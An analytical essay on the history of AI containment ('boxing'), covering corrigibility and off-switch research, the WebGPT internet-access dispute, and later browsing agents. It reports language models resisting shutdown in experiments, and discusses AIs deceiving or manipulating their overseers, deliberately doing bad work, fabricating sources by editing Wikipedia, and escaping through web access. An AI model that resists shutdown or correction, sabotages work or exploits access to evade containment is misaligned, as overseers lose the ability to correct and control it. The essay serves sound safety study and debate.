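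The best-known illustration of the second premise comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). If a toaster design burns bread, they wrote, the next step isn't to add a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. Similarly, if programmers penalise an AI for deceiving them but leave it with a reason to deceive, it would search for kinds of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They thought it was a mistake to build a machine that runs such a search, even if everyone expects the search to fail.

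This is a good reason not to build an AI whose aims are known to be bad. But developers usually won't know whether the aims are bad, and a restraint can be insurance against having got them wrong. Bostrom thought boxing an AI worked well alongside giving it modest aims, since two independent safeguards are better than one. A hostile AI can also be useful, and *Superintelligence 13* mentions that both Grace and Christiano had written about general methods for getting hostile agents to do useful work.

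A commenter in the following week's discussion, *Superintelligence 14*, made a moral argument for the same point. If it is wrong to create a mind that wants to serve, the commenter asked, isn't it worse to create one that doesn't and force it to? This favours alignment over containment where both are possible, but it doesn't help developers who can't tell which kind of mind they have made.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that shared aims mattered so much. He argued that people trust their neighbours because institutions keep the peace, not because they have checked their neighbours' values, and that AIs could live under the same institutions. Bostrom, however, argued in his book that legal and economic penalties work only where there is a balance of power. They would not restrain an AI that had pulled far ahead of everyone else, as he expected one might in a fast or moderate takeoff.

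The second premise also needs some reason to expect conflict by default. The usual reason is that an AI with almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying switched on and keeping that goal. In Russell's version, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds gaps in this argument. An AI may have many aims, and if it also cares about what people want, it may have more reason to accept shutdown than to resist it. A global catastrophe would also badly set back many goals. A general reason to stay switched on therefore doesn't establish that an AI would resist shutdown when its own actions were leading to such a catastrophe.

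There is now some experimental evidence. Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructing them to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by DeepMind researchers, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in all three models tested. Thorstad thinks these results only weakly support fears of catastrophe, since nothing harmful was at stake. The resistance also looks more like confusion about priorities than hostility, because an opponent wouldn't normally give way just because a request was clearer, though a cleverer one might if it recognised the test.

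### How much depends on a fast takeoff

The third premise matters most to how researchers should spend their time. If developers can safely restrain an AI as good as a human researcher, they could set a thousand copies of it to work on alignment at human speed. They would get about five and a half years' worth of one researcher's work if an AI that nobody can restrain arrives two days later, and a thousand years' worth if it arrives a year later. A box that is hardly worth building for a two-day gap may be the most valuable thing they build if the gap lasts a year.

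A slow takeoff isn't a decisive argument for boxing. The thousand copies might do bad work on purpose, and somebody would have to be able to detect it. If the first premise is right, the restraints will still fail at some point, so people would eventually have to solve the problem of aims.

The argument supports the conclusion that people will eventually have to get a superintelligence's aims right, whatever the speed of takeoff. It gives weaker support to the conclusion that restraints aren't worth much research in the meantime, because that does depend on the speed of takeoff. Christiano rejected the third premise and expected a slow takeoff, but alignment was still his main subject. The popularity of alignment research by the late 2010s is therefore poor evidence that everyone in the field expected a fast takeoff.

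### AIs that accept correction

Developers could try to build an AI that lets them correct it, so that a mistake in its aims needn't be final. This option lies between locking the AI up and trusting its aims completely.

Soares and colleagues called an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. It should tolerate or help with attempts to change it or switch it off, and it shouldn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the failure, and make sure any new AI it builds is corrigible too.

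They studied a small part of this, an AI with a shutdown button. Suppose the AI expects a utility of 100 from carrying on and 20 from shutting down. It will then try to stop anyone pressing the button. If shutting down is worth more than carrying on, it will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by alarming its programmers. Armstrong's utility indifference, which he had also considered for oracles, adds a correction to the utility of shutting down, here 80, so that both outcomes are worth the same. The AI then has no reason to cause or prevent the button press, and it shuts down when somebody presses the button.

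An AI that is indifferent to its off switch has no reason to preserve it, which is a known gap in this approach. Soares and colleagues imagined such an AI writing software for heavy machinery. Making the machines stop when somebody presses the button would take a little extra work. Leaving this out makes shutdown worse, but the correction grows to cover the loss, so the AI skips the work. They proved that it would not make even the smallest sacrifice to keep its shutdown behaviour, however much harm losing it would cause.

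Indifference can also give the AI a reason to press the button. In their example, the AI gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. But this AI chooses as if the button will never be pressed. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the AI values the plan at 10. Such an AI would arrange its own shutdown whenever it got bad news. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements, and they described the problem as wide open.

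Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) looks at systems that learn by trial and error. Its example is a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so the average reward for a trip outside is only 0.5. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the boxes from outside. The paper's remedy is to make the robot learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. The robot then has no reason to avoid interruptions or to seek them.

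Orseau and Armstrong proved that one standard learning method, Q-learning, is already safely interruptible and that another, Sarsa, needs only a simple change. MIRI welcomed the result in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) as a new angle of attack on corrigibility. But Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had given the agent a correct reward for its task, whereas the fear about superintelligence is that its designers will get the reward wrong. They were also unsure whether every learning method could be changed so easily. And a robot that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no more reason than the indifferent AI to keep its red button working.

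Russell wanted the machine to have its own reason to keep its off switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which he co-wrote, describes a robot that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. If the person reaches for the switch, the robot treats this as evidence that it was about to do something bad. Russell made this idea central to his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*.

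Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Asking first is worth 6 on average if she stops the robot exactly when the action is bad, so the robot does best by leaving her in charge.

But if the owner decides wrongly 40% of the time, asking is worth only 2 and the robot no longer gains from it. With equal stakes like these, a robot that favours going ahead should defer only if its owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. Once it is 99% sure it is right, it should defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. A superintelligence might see adults in the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis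 of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates their result as a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking and isn't much use.

Soares and colleagues had already raised a different objection, that an AI can be uncertain about the details within a badly chosen framework. If its makers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, it may investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people.

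*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends Russell's approach by treating the shutdown command as an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to rewrite a goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts updates. When researchers gave language models the rewritten goal in a programming test, the models did much less to avoid correction. Thorstad complains that technical fixes for shutdown greatly reduce performance, which brings back the trade-off that made boxes unattractive. It also matters who does the correcting. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) examines which language models accept correction without being exploitable, since a model that gives way to every user will also give way to malicious ones.

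### From "control" to "alignment"

The vocabulary changed over the same years. Bostrom's "control problem" had covered both boxing an AI and shaping its aims. In slides from January 2017, he still listed "scalable control" as something to solve and included corrigibility among the research topics (Bostrom 2017).

A chronology in *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a LessWrong discussion, traces "alignment" to the phrase "the value alignment problem" in an essay Russell wrote in November 2014. Rob Bensinger of MIRI picked the phrase up, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015 and Christiano was using it by 2016. In 2018 "alignment" appeared in the title of a widely read newsletter and in the name of the Alignment Forum. Russell went back to "control", which is in the subtitle of his 2019 book.

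Christiano's blog replaced "control" with "alignment" in its name. A February 2016 entry for it on what is now the Alignment Forum was titled *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, and the blog's address contained "ai-control". The LessWrong chronology dates the change to "AI Alignment" between 2016 and 2018. A bibliography entry for a post of 19 November 2016 already gives the new name, but the entry may have been updated later.

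In that post, *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”* (2016), Christiano already used "control" to mean getting AI systems to try to do the right thing, and "value alignment" for the narrower job of building systems that share human preferences. Bensinger later persuaded him to call the first of these "alignment", so the change of name did not mean he was giving up on boxes. In April 2018 Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, and noted that this left out putting an AI in a very secure box. The meaning of "alignment" never entirely settled. *Don't call it AI alignment*, on the EA Forum, notes that the term still conflicts with Russell's "value alignment" and Christiano's "intent alignment".

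Nobody seems to have polled the field on boxing at the time, so the majority view can only be inferred from remarks like these. Christiano thought in 2018 that there was a tentative consensus in favor of preventing a conflict of aims rather than coping with one. According to LessWrong's reference page, boxing is unlikely to work for long but may add some safety in the meantime. Bostrom had written something similar in 2014. Neither he nor the page's editors estimated how long a box would have to last to be worth the trouble.

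## Should language models be kept off the internet? The WebGPT dispute

In December 2021 OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a web browser. People had argued for two decades about whether to connect a hypothetical superintelligence to the internet, and OpenAI had now connected a much weaker AI. The decision's critics and some of its defenders had long worried about the dangers of advanced AI.

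### What WebGPT could reach

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, wanted a model that could answer open-ended questions in a paragraph or more and cite its sources. A program gave the model a written summary with the question, part of a web page, the quotations the model had saved and its past actions. The model replied with one command from a short list. It could search with Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, look for a phrase, scroll, go back, save a quotation or stop. The program carried out the command and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only record of its earlier steps. After at most 100 actions, the model wrote an answer from its saved quotations.

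GPT-3 had not been trained to use these commands, so the team recorded people answering questions with the same browser and trained the model to imitate about 6,000 of these demonstrations. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the team used most of the comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the second model scored highest. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the most popular answers on the forum Reddit 69% of the time. On a test about common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true. But it sometimes relied on bad sources, and one answer included the claim that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

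Nakano and colleagues also considered the risks of giving a model live access to the web. If it could fill in forms, they wrote, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. Reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behavior once the model happened to try it, even if no human demonstrator had done it. They judged the risk from WebGPT very low because it could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links. They added that a capable enough system could expand its own privileges, citing a science-fiction novel for the idea, but that WebGPT was far from capable enough.

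The 2002 rules of the AI-box game had already mentioned a connection like this. Yudkowsky gave the example of a gatekeeper who allows the AI "input-only" access to the internet, over a link that can send simple page requests. He said a real AI could obviously use this to escape.

Requesting a page also sends information out, so such a link is not really input-only. A search for the weather in Oslo, for example, sends those words to another computer. Under web standards, a simple page request should not change anything at the other end, but a LessWrong commenter pointed out in December 2021 that many websites don't follow this rule. Browsers used to save time by fetching links before anyone clicked on them. Browser makers became more cautious after this logged users out of websites and deleted their files. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of WebGPT that following links can have side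 effects.

By the standard of 2002, WebGPT was out of the box. It was also harmless, because it often struggled with unfamiliar questions, whereas Yudkowsky had been thinking of a mind far beyond any human's. The LessWrong discussion began when a user asked whether OpenAI had let GPT-3 out of the box and, if so, what to learn from it. One person replied that the only reason OpenAI had not released an AGI was that it didn't have one. Another said that people who talk about boxing should admit that the organisations likely to build AGI don't do it. Someone answered that true AI boxing had never been tried, adapting a joke usually made about communism.

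### Hilton's defence

Jacob Hilton, who led the project with three other researchers, explained its purpose in early 2022 in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. He wanted language models to rarely state "negligent falsehoods", meaning claims that are unacceptably likely to be false when the model could have detected this. He saw this as practice for aligning much more capable systems. Browsing helped because the model had to quote its sources, and it is easier for a person to check whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true.

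Hilton took seriously the worry that such work would encourage people to let AIs out of the box, but he thought the case for it was weak. His argument was roughly this:

1. The more capable an AI is, the less access to the outside world it needs to do harm.
2. Restrictions therefore have to be severe to make AI meaningfully safer.
3. Severe restrictions would cost research more than anyone could easily justify.
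4. Experiments with weak models reveal problems while little is at stake, and teach an organisation how to assess and monitor risks.

The step from 1 to 2 is weaker than it looks. Developers restrict one model at a time, and a moderate restriction can be enough for a moderately capable model, even if a superintelligence could probably do with a little access what a weaker AI would need a lot to do. WebGPT, for example, could run searches and follow links but not use forms, which was one of its developers' reasons for thinking it safe. Hilton could fairly reply that the model's weakness mattered more than the restriction on forms, since even an unrestricted WebGPT would have been unlikely to do much harm.

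The argument that researchers can learn from early failures while the harm is small depends on takeoff speed. Hilton listed a slow takeoff among the conditions that would make his research most valuable. When a reader asked about this, he said that in a fast takeoff people would be less likely to spot frightening kinds of misalignment, such as deliberate deception to win approval, before it was too late. The reader expected a fast takeoff but was not sure it would make the work much less useful, because a leading project might be a few months ahead and use that time to train more capable AIs with the help of honest ones.

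Hilton also raised an objection to his own view. For a while, AIs might be powerful enough to do great harm but unable to break out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. If developers were already used to connecting their models to the internet by then, they would be giving up a sandbox that still worked. He did not find this persuasive but invited others to make the case better. He suggested a "bright line" at training models on tasks that need real side effects in the world, and thought developers should consider carefully before crossing it. The assistant he hoped to see within a few years would use text to do any reasonable task that did not require such effects.

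### Habryka's objections

Oliver Habryka, who ran the team behind LessWrong, took up the argument on the forum in August 2022. He agreed that connecting GPT-3 to the internet was not dangerous at its current level of ability. But he described WebGPT as approximately reinforcement learning on the internet, which he thought was about the worst direction AI research could take, because it rewards a model for acting in an environment that people can't supervise well and where many actions have permanent effects. He expected the work mainly to lead more people to do the same.

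The description only partly fits the system. The team did use reinforcement learning on the live web, and judges preferred the result 58% of the time to a model that only imitated people. But choosing the best of 64 answers did better, at 68%, and adding reinforcement learning to that helped little, so the team left it out of the models it evaluated in most detail. Paul Christiano, who joined the discussion on Hilton's side, added that the reward came from people's judgements of answers and browsing, so the model was not rewarded for any long-term effect it might have on the web.

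Habryka's forecast was more accurate than his description, since developers did go on to train agents by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. He also thought that rewarding a model for people's approval would make it more strategic and more likely to deceive. Nakano and colleagues had reported a milder form of this problem. Their method gave the model an incentive to pick references that would convince its judges, even if those references misrepresented the evidence, and they saw early signs of this in its habit of accepting whatever a question assumed. But that incentive comes from training on approval and would exist without a browser. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew had the same problem.

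Habryka found Hilton's reasoning about boxing baffling. He argued that if even a little access lets a capable AI do great harm, that is a reason to restrict access heavily, whereas Hilton seemed to conclude that researchers should not bother because it would be inconvenient. Boxing is burdensome, but Habryka thought OpenAI's first job was to lead by taking the obvious precautions anyway. He also doubted that the burden was heavy yet, since he knew of almost nobody else training a model so directly on the internet.

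He also disagreed that only severe limits help. Keeping a model off the internet would make it harder for the model to build a good picture of the world and to learn how to manipulate people. This benefit is smaller for a language model, which has already read so much about people. But a model without live access still has fewer opportunities to try something and see how people respond, which it can't do by reading old text. Partial limits also rule out particular harms, such as false edits to Wikipedia, whatever the model knows.

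Hilton and Habryka disagreed less about early experiments. Habryka generally agreed with looking for risky behaviour as soon as possible. He wanted strong safeguards around such work and a clear statement that researchers should soon stop doing it, and he thought the WebGPT paper had not conveyed this.

### Christiano's trade-off

Christiano had left OpenAI by the time WebGPT appeared, but its makers thanked him and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project. He had also told members of the team that he thought the case for serious risk was very weak.

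Christiano argued that developers should judge a restriction by the model it leads them to build. A company that needs a certain amount of useful work can get it from a weaker model with good tools or a stronger model with poor ones. He preferred the weaker model because he thought most of the danger came from intelligence. He most feared AIs that pursue results in ways people don't understand, or that behave well only until they have a chance to do otherwise, and he thought making models more intelligent would bring both sooner. In his view, taking away internet access would make a model only a tiny bit safer but much less useful, and developers would then make up the loss with a more intelligent model.

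The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It compares two models that can do the same job, though the weaker one needs web access. The overall risk is the chance that a model has dangerous aims multiplied by the chance that it would then cause a catastrophe.

| Model | Chance of dangerous aims | Chance of catastrophe if so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, with web access | 1% | 10% | 0.10% |
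| Stronger, in a leaky box | 4% | 16% | 0.64% |
| Stronger, in a tight box | 4% | 2% | 0.08% |
| Stronger, with web access | 4% | 20% | 0.80% |

If the box is leaky, the weaker model with web access is more than six times as safe as the stronger one without it. Christiano expected boxes to be leaky because he thought that an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous with internet access would very probably be dangerous without it. The leaky box in the table therefore prevents only a fifth of the catastrophes that the stronger model would otherwise cause. The tight box prevents nine in ten, which reverses his conclusion by making the stronger model slightly safer than the weaker one. The two are equally risky if the box prevents seven in eight.

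He also assumed that a model capable enough to make up for losing internet access would be more dangerous in general. A LessWrong commenter questioned this, arguing that intelligence doesn't lie on a single scale. Developers might prefer an AI that excels at its task but lacks much of the knowledge it would need to act against them, and boxing is partly a way to keep that knowledge from it. If the stronger model's extra ability were all in, say, organic chemistry, it might be no more likely than the weaker one to have dangerous aims and no better at acting on them. Boxing it would then make it the safer choice, even if the box leaked. But an AI with such uneven abilities would be hard to build from a language model.

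The comparison in the table also assumes that a company which allows web access will settle for the weaker model. A company under commercial pressure may instead train the stronger model and connect it to the web, which is the most dangerous combination in the table. Christiano's argument does not defend this combination, because it supports web access only if the company accepts a less intelligent model in return.

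### An AI you could turn your back on

Habryka suggested that many researchers already planned to take AIs they knew to be misaligned, box them and use them for alignment research. Christiano replied that developers should build an AI that would not stab them if it had a knife and their backs were turned, or not build one at all. A laboratory that depends on a box to hold a hostile AI is in a very unstable position, since one leak could be catastrophic.

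This resembles the toaster argument in *Corrigibility*, and the same reply applies, that a box can be insurance for developers who are unsure what they have built. Christiano partly accepted this, agreeing that developers should also avoid handing the AI a knife while they looked away. But he thought web access would give an AI little power compared with the opportunities a useful AI would need anyway, such as helping to build its successors. He considered some forms of boxing worthwhile, mostly ones that concern the details of how developers train a model, and ranked a rule against browsing among the less useful.

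His point is persuasive for an AI that helps run a laboratory, since it would hardly need a browser to cause trouble. It is less so for a model that only answers questions, which can otherwise affect the world only through its readers.

### The argument from precedent

Nobody in the dispute thought WebGPT itself was dangerous, so much of the argument was about the example it would set. Habryka thought other companies would follow that example, and said the start-up Adept seemed to be doing so already. He also feared that browsing would make AI much more profitable and so bring powerful systems sooner.

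Christiano thought a habit of boxing could also set a bad precedent. If people believe that an AI without internet access is safe, they may tolerate a much more intelligent AI before becoming alarmed. He also did not accept that small failures necessarily teach people to tolerate large ones. If a successor to WebGPT learned to get high scores by cheating, he argued, the direct harm would be close to zero, and other researchers would have a vivid example of what to guard against.

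Another commenter noted that Facebook's AI researchers had published a model with access to a search engine six months before WebGPT. If OpenAI was following others, its example mattered less. Habryka thought the comparison was inexact, because Facebook's system only wrote a search query and received documents. WebGPT could start new searches and choose which links to follow, which made it more like an agent.

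The two sides also disagreed about how much risk to attribute to WebGPT. Christiano said he would see things very differently if it accounted for more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Habryka thought 1% was a more reasonable starting point, since he estimated that the work occupied 4% or 5% of the company's research staff. The figures differed partly because Christiano was counting only direct danger, which he attributed overwhelmingly to training more intelligent models and releasing them to the public. He agreed that a project's share of the company's work would be a better guide if one also counted indirect effects, such as helping OpenAI raise money. He could imagine that publishing WebGPT had done more harm than good by making this kind of AI look exciting, but he did not believe it had.

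Later events don't settle whether WebGPT set the precedent Habryka feared. Companies did connect their models to the web, but they would have had a strong reason to do so even if OpenAI had never published the paper, because a chatbot without information about this week's news has an obvious defect. Christiano believed the team would probably have dropped the project if somebody had shown it was seriously harmful. He was less confident about OpenAI as a whole, and feared that in other cases it was fairly likely to do risky things despite good arguments against them.

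Nakano and colleagues proposed their own precedent, that the burden of proof for giving models web access should rise as they become more capable, "even at train time". They also suggested that developers could use tripwires to catch a model exploiting its access. The rule is sensible and goes some way towards Habryka's position. But they did not say what evidence would be enough for a model of a given ability, or who would judge it, so a company could accept the rule and still connect every model it built.

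### Did the companies' plans depend on boxes?

Habryka's other complaint was that the companies were relying on boxes while doing little to maintain them. He had gathered from conversations with people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic that they hoped to get far enough ahead with strategies that resembled boxing. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, asked whom he had been talking to. Shah had trouble naming anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who was interested in extensive boxing, and knew of only a small minority at DeepMind. He guessed that Habryka had heard people describe alignment methods that Habryka thought would obviously fail, and had assumed that they also expected failure and were relying on boxing. Shah thought they probably expected the methods to work.

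Habryka answered with a passage from OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (24 August 2022). It proposes training AIs to do alignment research and says language models are well suited to this. It says they are not independent agents with their own goals, and that for this work "they don't need unrestricted access to the internet". Habryka read this as a plan to limit what the AIs could do to the world. He said this was the strategy he had in mind, whether or not "boxing" was exactly the right word for it.

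Shah pointed to the paragraph before it, which argues that an AI for alignment research can be narrower than a general one and should therefore be easier to align. He thought OpenAI planned to keep a system off the internet during training, to help align it, and could connect it afterwards. That differs from building a hostile AI and relying on the box to contain it. Habryka agreed that connecting a model during training and disconnecting it later would make little sense, and said much of his objection to WebGPT was that OpenAI had trained it on the live internet.

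The document supports Shah more than Habryka. OpenAI says it wants models so well aligned that human researchers can hand them almost all the intellectual work of alignment research and review the results. An AI that needed a box would not meet that description. In its remark about the internet, OpenAI describes only what the work requires and doesn't promise to withhold anything. The plan also lists future versions of WebGPT as possible foundations for its research assistants, so OpenAI can hardly have considered browsing off limits.

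Still, the plan might also require boxing. OpenAI concedes that even the least capable models that can help with alignment may be too dangerous if they are not properly aligned. In that case, researchers would have to align the assistant before it could help them, or find a way to use it safely while it was not properly aligned.

Habryka thought that other people were relying on restraint for this reason. He recalled Carl Shulman talking about boxing AIs, denying them lasting memory and having them compete with and inform on one another, in the hope of preventing something like a violent revolution. Habryka argued that direct internet access would make it nearly impossible to keep an AI from preserving information between sessions. Christiano replied that in such schemes the main obstacle to an uprising would be the other AIs, and that a secure box would matter much less. He also thought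 these schemes were less typical than Habryka believed. As he understood it, most people mainly hoped that AIs powerful enough to greatly improve the situation would arrive before AIs powerful enough to defeat everyone.

The two were partly arguing about what counts as a box. If a box is only a sealed machine with a narrow channel, hardly any company planned to rely on one in 2022. Habryka had a better case if boxing also includes resetting an AI's memory, limiting its tools and having other AIs watch it, but then most of the measures he cared about could be applied to a model with a browser.

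### Browsing as an ordinary feature

In 2026 the leading chatbots routinely search the web while they answer, often without the user asking them to, and list their sources much as WebGPT did. Many can also act on what they find. OpenAI's Operator could fill in forms and place orders on websites, which WebGPT's developers had deliberately prevented their model from doing. Hilton had drawn his bright line at training on tasks with real side effects. Developers can avoid those effects by training agents on copies of websites, where a mistaken order isn't real, but the released products have real side effects every day.

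Companies have not made the trade-off between capability and internet access that Christiano recommended, since their models have gained both. They did learn from early failures, as Hilton had hoped, but those failures occurred in public products as well as in research models.

Habryka's partial limits remain in use mainly as settings for particular jobs. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had no internet access when it was released in May 2025, because it could do much of its work on a copy of the user's files. Within weeks OpenAI let users turn access on. Users could also limit the agent to chosen websites, or to simple requests that fetch pages, which is close to the access WebGPT had.

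## Did the safety community give up on boxing too early?

In August 2022 Habryka and Christiano were still arguing about a research model that could click on links. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot that searched the web as it answered. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and on 23 March it announced plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other companies' services. By April hobbyists were running home-made agents such as AutoGPT.

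### How safety writers reacted

Bing's chatbot insulted and threatened some of its first users, and it could find what people had written about it. In February 2023, a LessWrong user posted "I Am Scared of Posting Negative Takes About Bing's AI", which LessWrong now lists under boxing.

Mowshowitz wrote about the plugins in *GPT-4 Plugs In* (2023). The first ones included Expedia for travel, Instacart for groceries and Wolfram for mathematics, and one from Zapier gave the model access to a user's accounts. OpenAI said its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and bypass safety restrictions, so it set some limits. ChatGPT's browser could only fetch pages, and the tool that ran code the model wrote worked in a sandbox with no internet access. Mowshowitz accepted that these were real restrictions, but pointed out that a user could get around them by choosing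 a different plugin. He saw enormous value in connecting GPT-4 to the internet and other programs, but thought it looked like the least safe option available.

Mowshowitz doubted, however, that plugins changed much. OpenAI already sold access to GPT-4 through an API, an interface that lets other people's programs use the model, so any developer could connect it to almost anything. He thought plugins added to the risk mainly by making this easy for people who couldn't program, by rewarding companies for building more connections, and by getting everyone into bad habits. OpenAI had also trained the model to use plugins when appropriate. Before that, developers had to explain each tool in the prompt and hope the model used it correctly, and a commenter accused Mowshowitz of misinformation for playing down the difference. Mowshowitz did grant that the trained version was substantially stronger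 than anything a user could improvise.

Hilton and Christiano had defended web access for a model they knew was weak. That defence was harder to make for GPT-4. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what GPT-4 could do when they released it, and that they would find out along with everyone else.

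Some readers of *GPT-4 Plugs In* thought this might be for the best. One preferred the models to be "terribly broken" while the stakes were low, so that people would learn how hard they are to steer. Another replied that if AI only made familiar nuisances worse, such as privacy breaches and ransomware, the public might get used to it and underestimate what could come later.

### The charge

One reader responded to the post with a short history of boxing. In the reader's account, Yudkowsky warned in the early 2000s that AI would kill everyone, technological optimists suggested a box, and he convinced them that it wouldn't work. Twenty years later the optimists agreed with him and didn't bother with one, which dismayed people who worried about safety. The reader thought Yudkowsky had been right about boxes, but wondered whether a strong push for them would have delayed Bing's chatbot and the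 plugins by a year or two. The reader also found it strange to complain that companies hadn't used boxes when "no one ever said 'this needs to happen'".

Another commenter described a compromise they had proposed the year before, in which developers would train an AI on data that contained nothing about humans or computers, keep it in a sandbox, and sell the games and art it made. Safety researchers had answered that this would gain only a little time, because it wouldn't hold the most superhuman AIs. According to the commenter, the researchers began to find the proposal reasonable a few months later, compared with what companies were doing.

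The same complaint had come up earlier in a question thread on the forum, around the time of the WebGPT dispute. One participant recalled that the community had mostly stopped talking about boxing after Yudkowsky's games, so companies were under no pressure to contain anything. Another disagreed, saying that most people accepted that a box wouldn't hold an improving AI for long but had never agreed on whether to build one anyway to gain some months or years.

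Recollections like these are weak evidence about a whole community, and some are wrong. The participant who said that discussion had stopped was writing from memory, and also recalled that Yudkowsky had played two games against LessWrong users and won both. Yudkowsky played five and lost two, and the first games took place seven years before LessWrong opened. The community also probably had no single view to remember. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) drew on interviews with 17 experts and reported more opposition to the standard positions than the interviewer expected. The field seemed more divided on important questions than an outsider might think.

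The criticism that the safety community gave up on boxing too early combines three claims that are easier to check separately: that people stopped discussing boxes, that nobody recommended imperfect ones, and that companies would have listened if somebody had.

### Did people stop discussing boxes?

The nearest thing to a count is LessWrong's list of posts about boxing. It has 19 posts from 2008 to 2015 (about two a year), 19 from 2016 to 2021 (about three a year), and 52 from 2022 to 2025 (13 a year).

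The recovery after the lull of 2016 and 2017 was narrow at first. Seven of the eight posts from 2019 are about oracles, and Stuart Armstrong wrote six of them. The big increase came in 2022, but 19 of that year's 23 posts appeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, so the products of 2023 did not cause the revival.

These figures are rough, but they are enough to show that discussion didn't stop. The whole forum grew a lot in 2022, and users added some of the labels long after the posts appeared. The list includes posts by people who attack boxing as well as by people who favour it, and even a post about human working memory.

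Academic work also continued. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* appeared in 2017, followed in 2018 by *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, a critical review that called the language for describing containment still too undeveloped for practical use.

Popular interest in arguments for boxing did decline, or perhaps never existed. Readers of LessWrong vote on posts, and "I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy", from December 2022, has 8 points. A post from August 2024, on whether catching AIs trying to escape would persuade developers to slow down, has 319. Readers also vote for good writing and well-known authors, so points are a poor measure of opinion. Still, a newcomer who read only the popular posts could easily have concluded that nobody was arguing for boxing any more.

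### Did anyone recommend an imperfect box?

Several people argued for work on containment well before 2023. In March 2014 the LessWrong post *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* argued that the first AGI would resemble the Chicago Pile, the first nuclear reactor, more than Trinity, the first atomic bomb test. It would be an obvious breakthrough but, with proper care, not immediately dangerous. For readers who disagreed, the post argued that if developers can't be persuaded to wait for a theoretically sound method, somebody still has to work out what precautions they should take.

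In 2016 Babcock and colleagues asked whether less burdensome containment could still reduce the risk. They urged people to start building it at once, even though a worrying AI might be decades away, because security software takes years to earn trust and standards take a long time to establish. They also wanted researchers to be able to fit containment into their ordinary work before it had to be perfect.

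By 2022 people were recommending containment for language models. Habryka wanted OpenAI to keep its models off the live internet, and *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered*, posted the same month, had the subtitle "Hint: Box It". That post considers the risk of adding channels between an AI and the people studying it. A new researcher, or a new tool for examining the model's internal workings, helps people understand the AI but also gives it another way to influence them. Whether a channel is worth adding depends on how much people learn through it, how capable the AI is and how secure the box is. Other researchers didn't think boxing could solve the whole problem but still wanted secure sandboxes for early training, when nobody can be sure what a system's aims will be.

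The best evidence about expert opinion comes from a survey held a month after OpenAI announced plugins. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts whether they agreed with 50 statements about what the leading AI companies should do, and 51 replied. One statement was that companies should contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, for example by boxing them or by air-gapping (keeping a computer disconnected from all networks). Of those who replied, 41 agreed, 3 disagreed, and the rest were neutral or didn't know.

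Several people who had taken part in the debate responded to Schuett and colleagues' survey, including Karnofsky, Muehlhauser, Shulman, Russell and Shah, but the published results don't show how each of them answered. With 80% of respondents supporting containment, it would be hard to argue that the group had dismissed boxing as useless. But that support was slightly below the average of 85% for all 50 statements, and well below the 98% who wanted outside audits before a company released a powerful model.

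The statement was also easy to accept because it didn't specify when companies should act. People who thought no model would need a box for ten years could agree with it, and so could people who wanted GPT-4 disconnected immediately. Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement. Another statement, that companies should place appropriate restrictions on powerful models after release, was closer to the dispute over plugins because it gave internet access as an example. Fifty of the 51 agreed and nobody disagreed, but the statement also covered who could use a model and for what, so it doesn't show how many would have kept ChatGPT offline. The survey is also from 2023, so it doesn't show what the same people thought in 2015.

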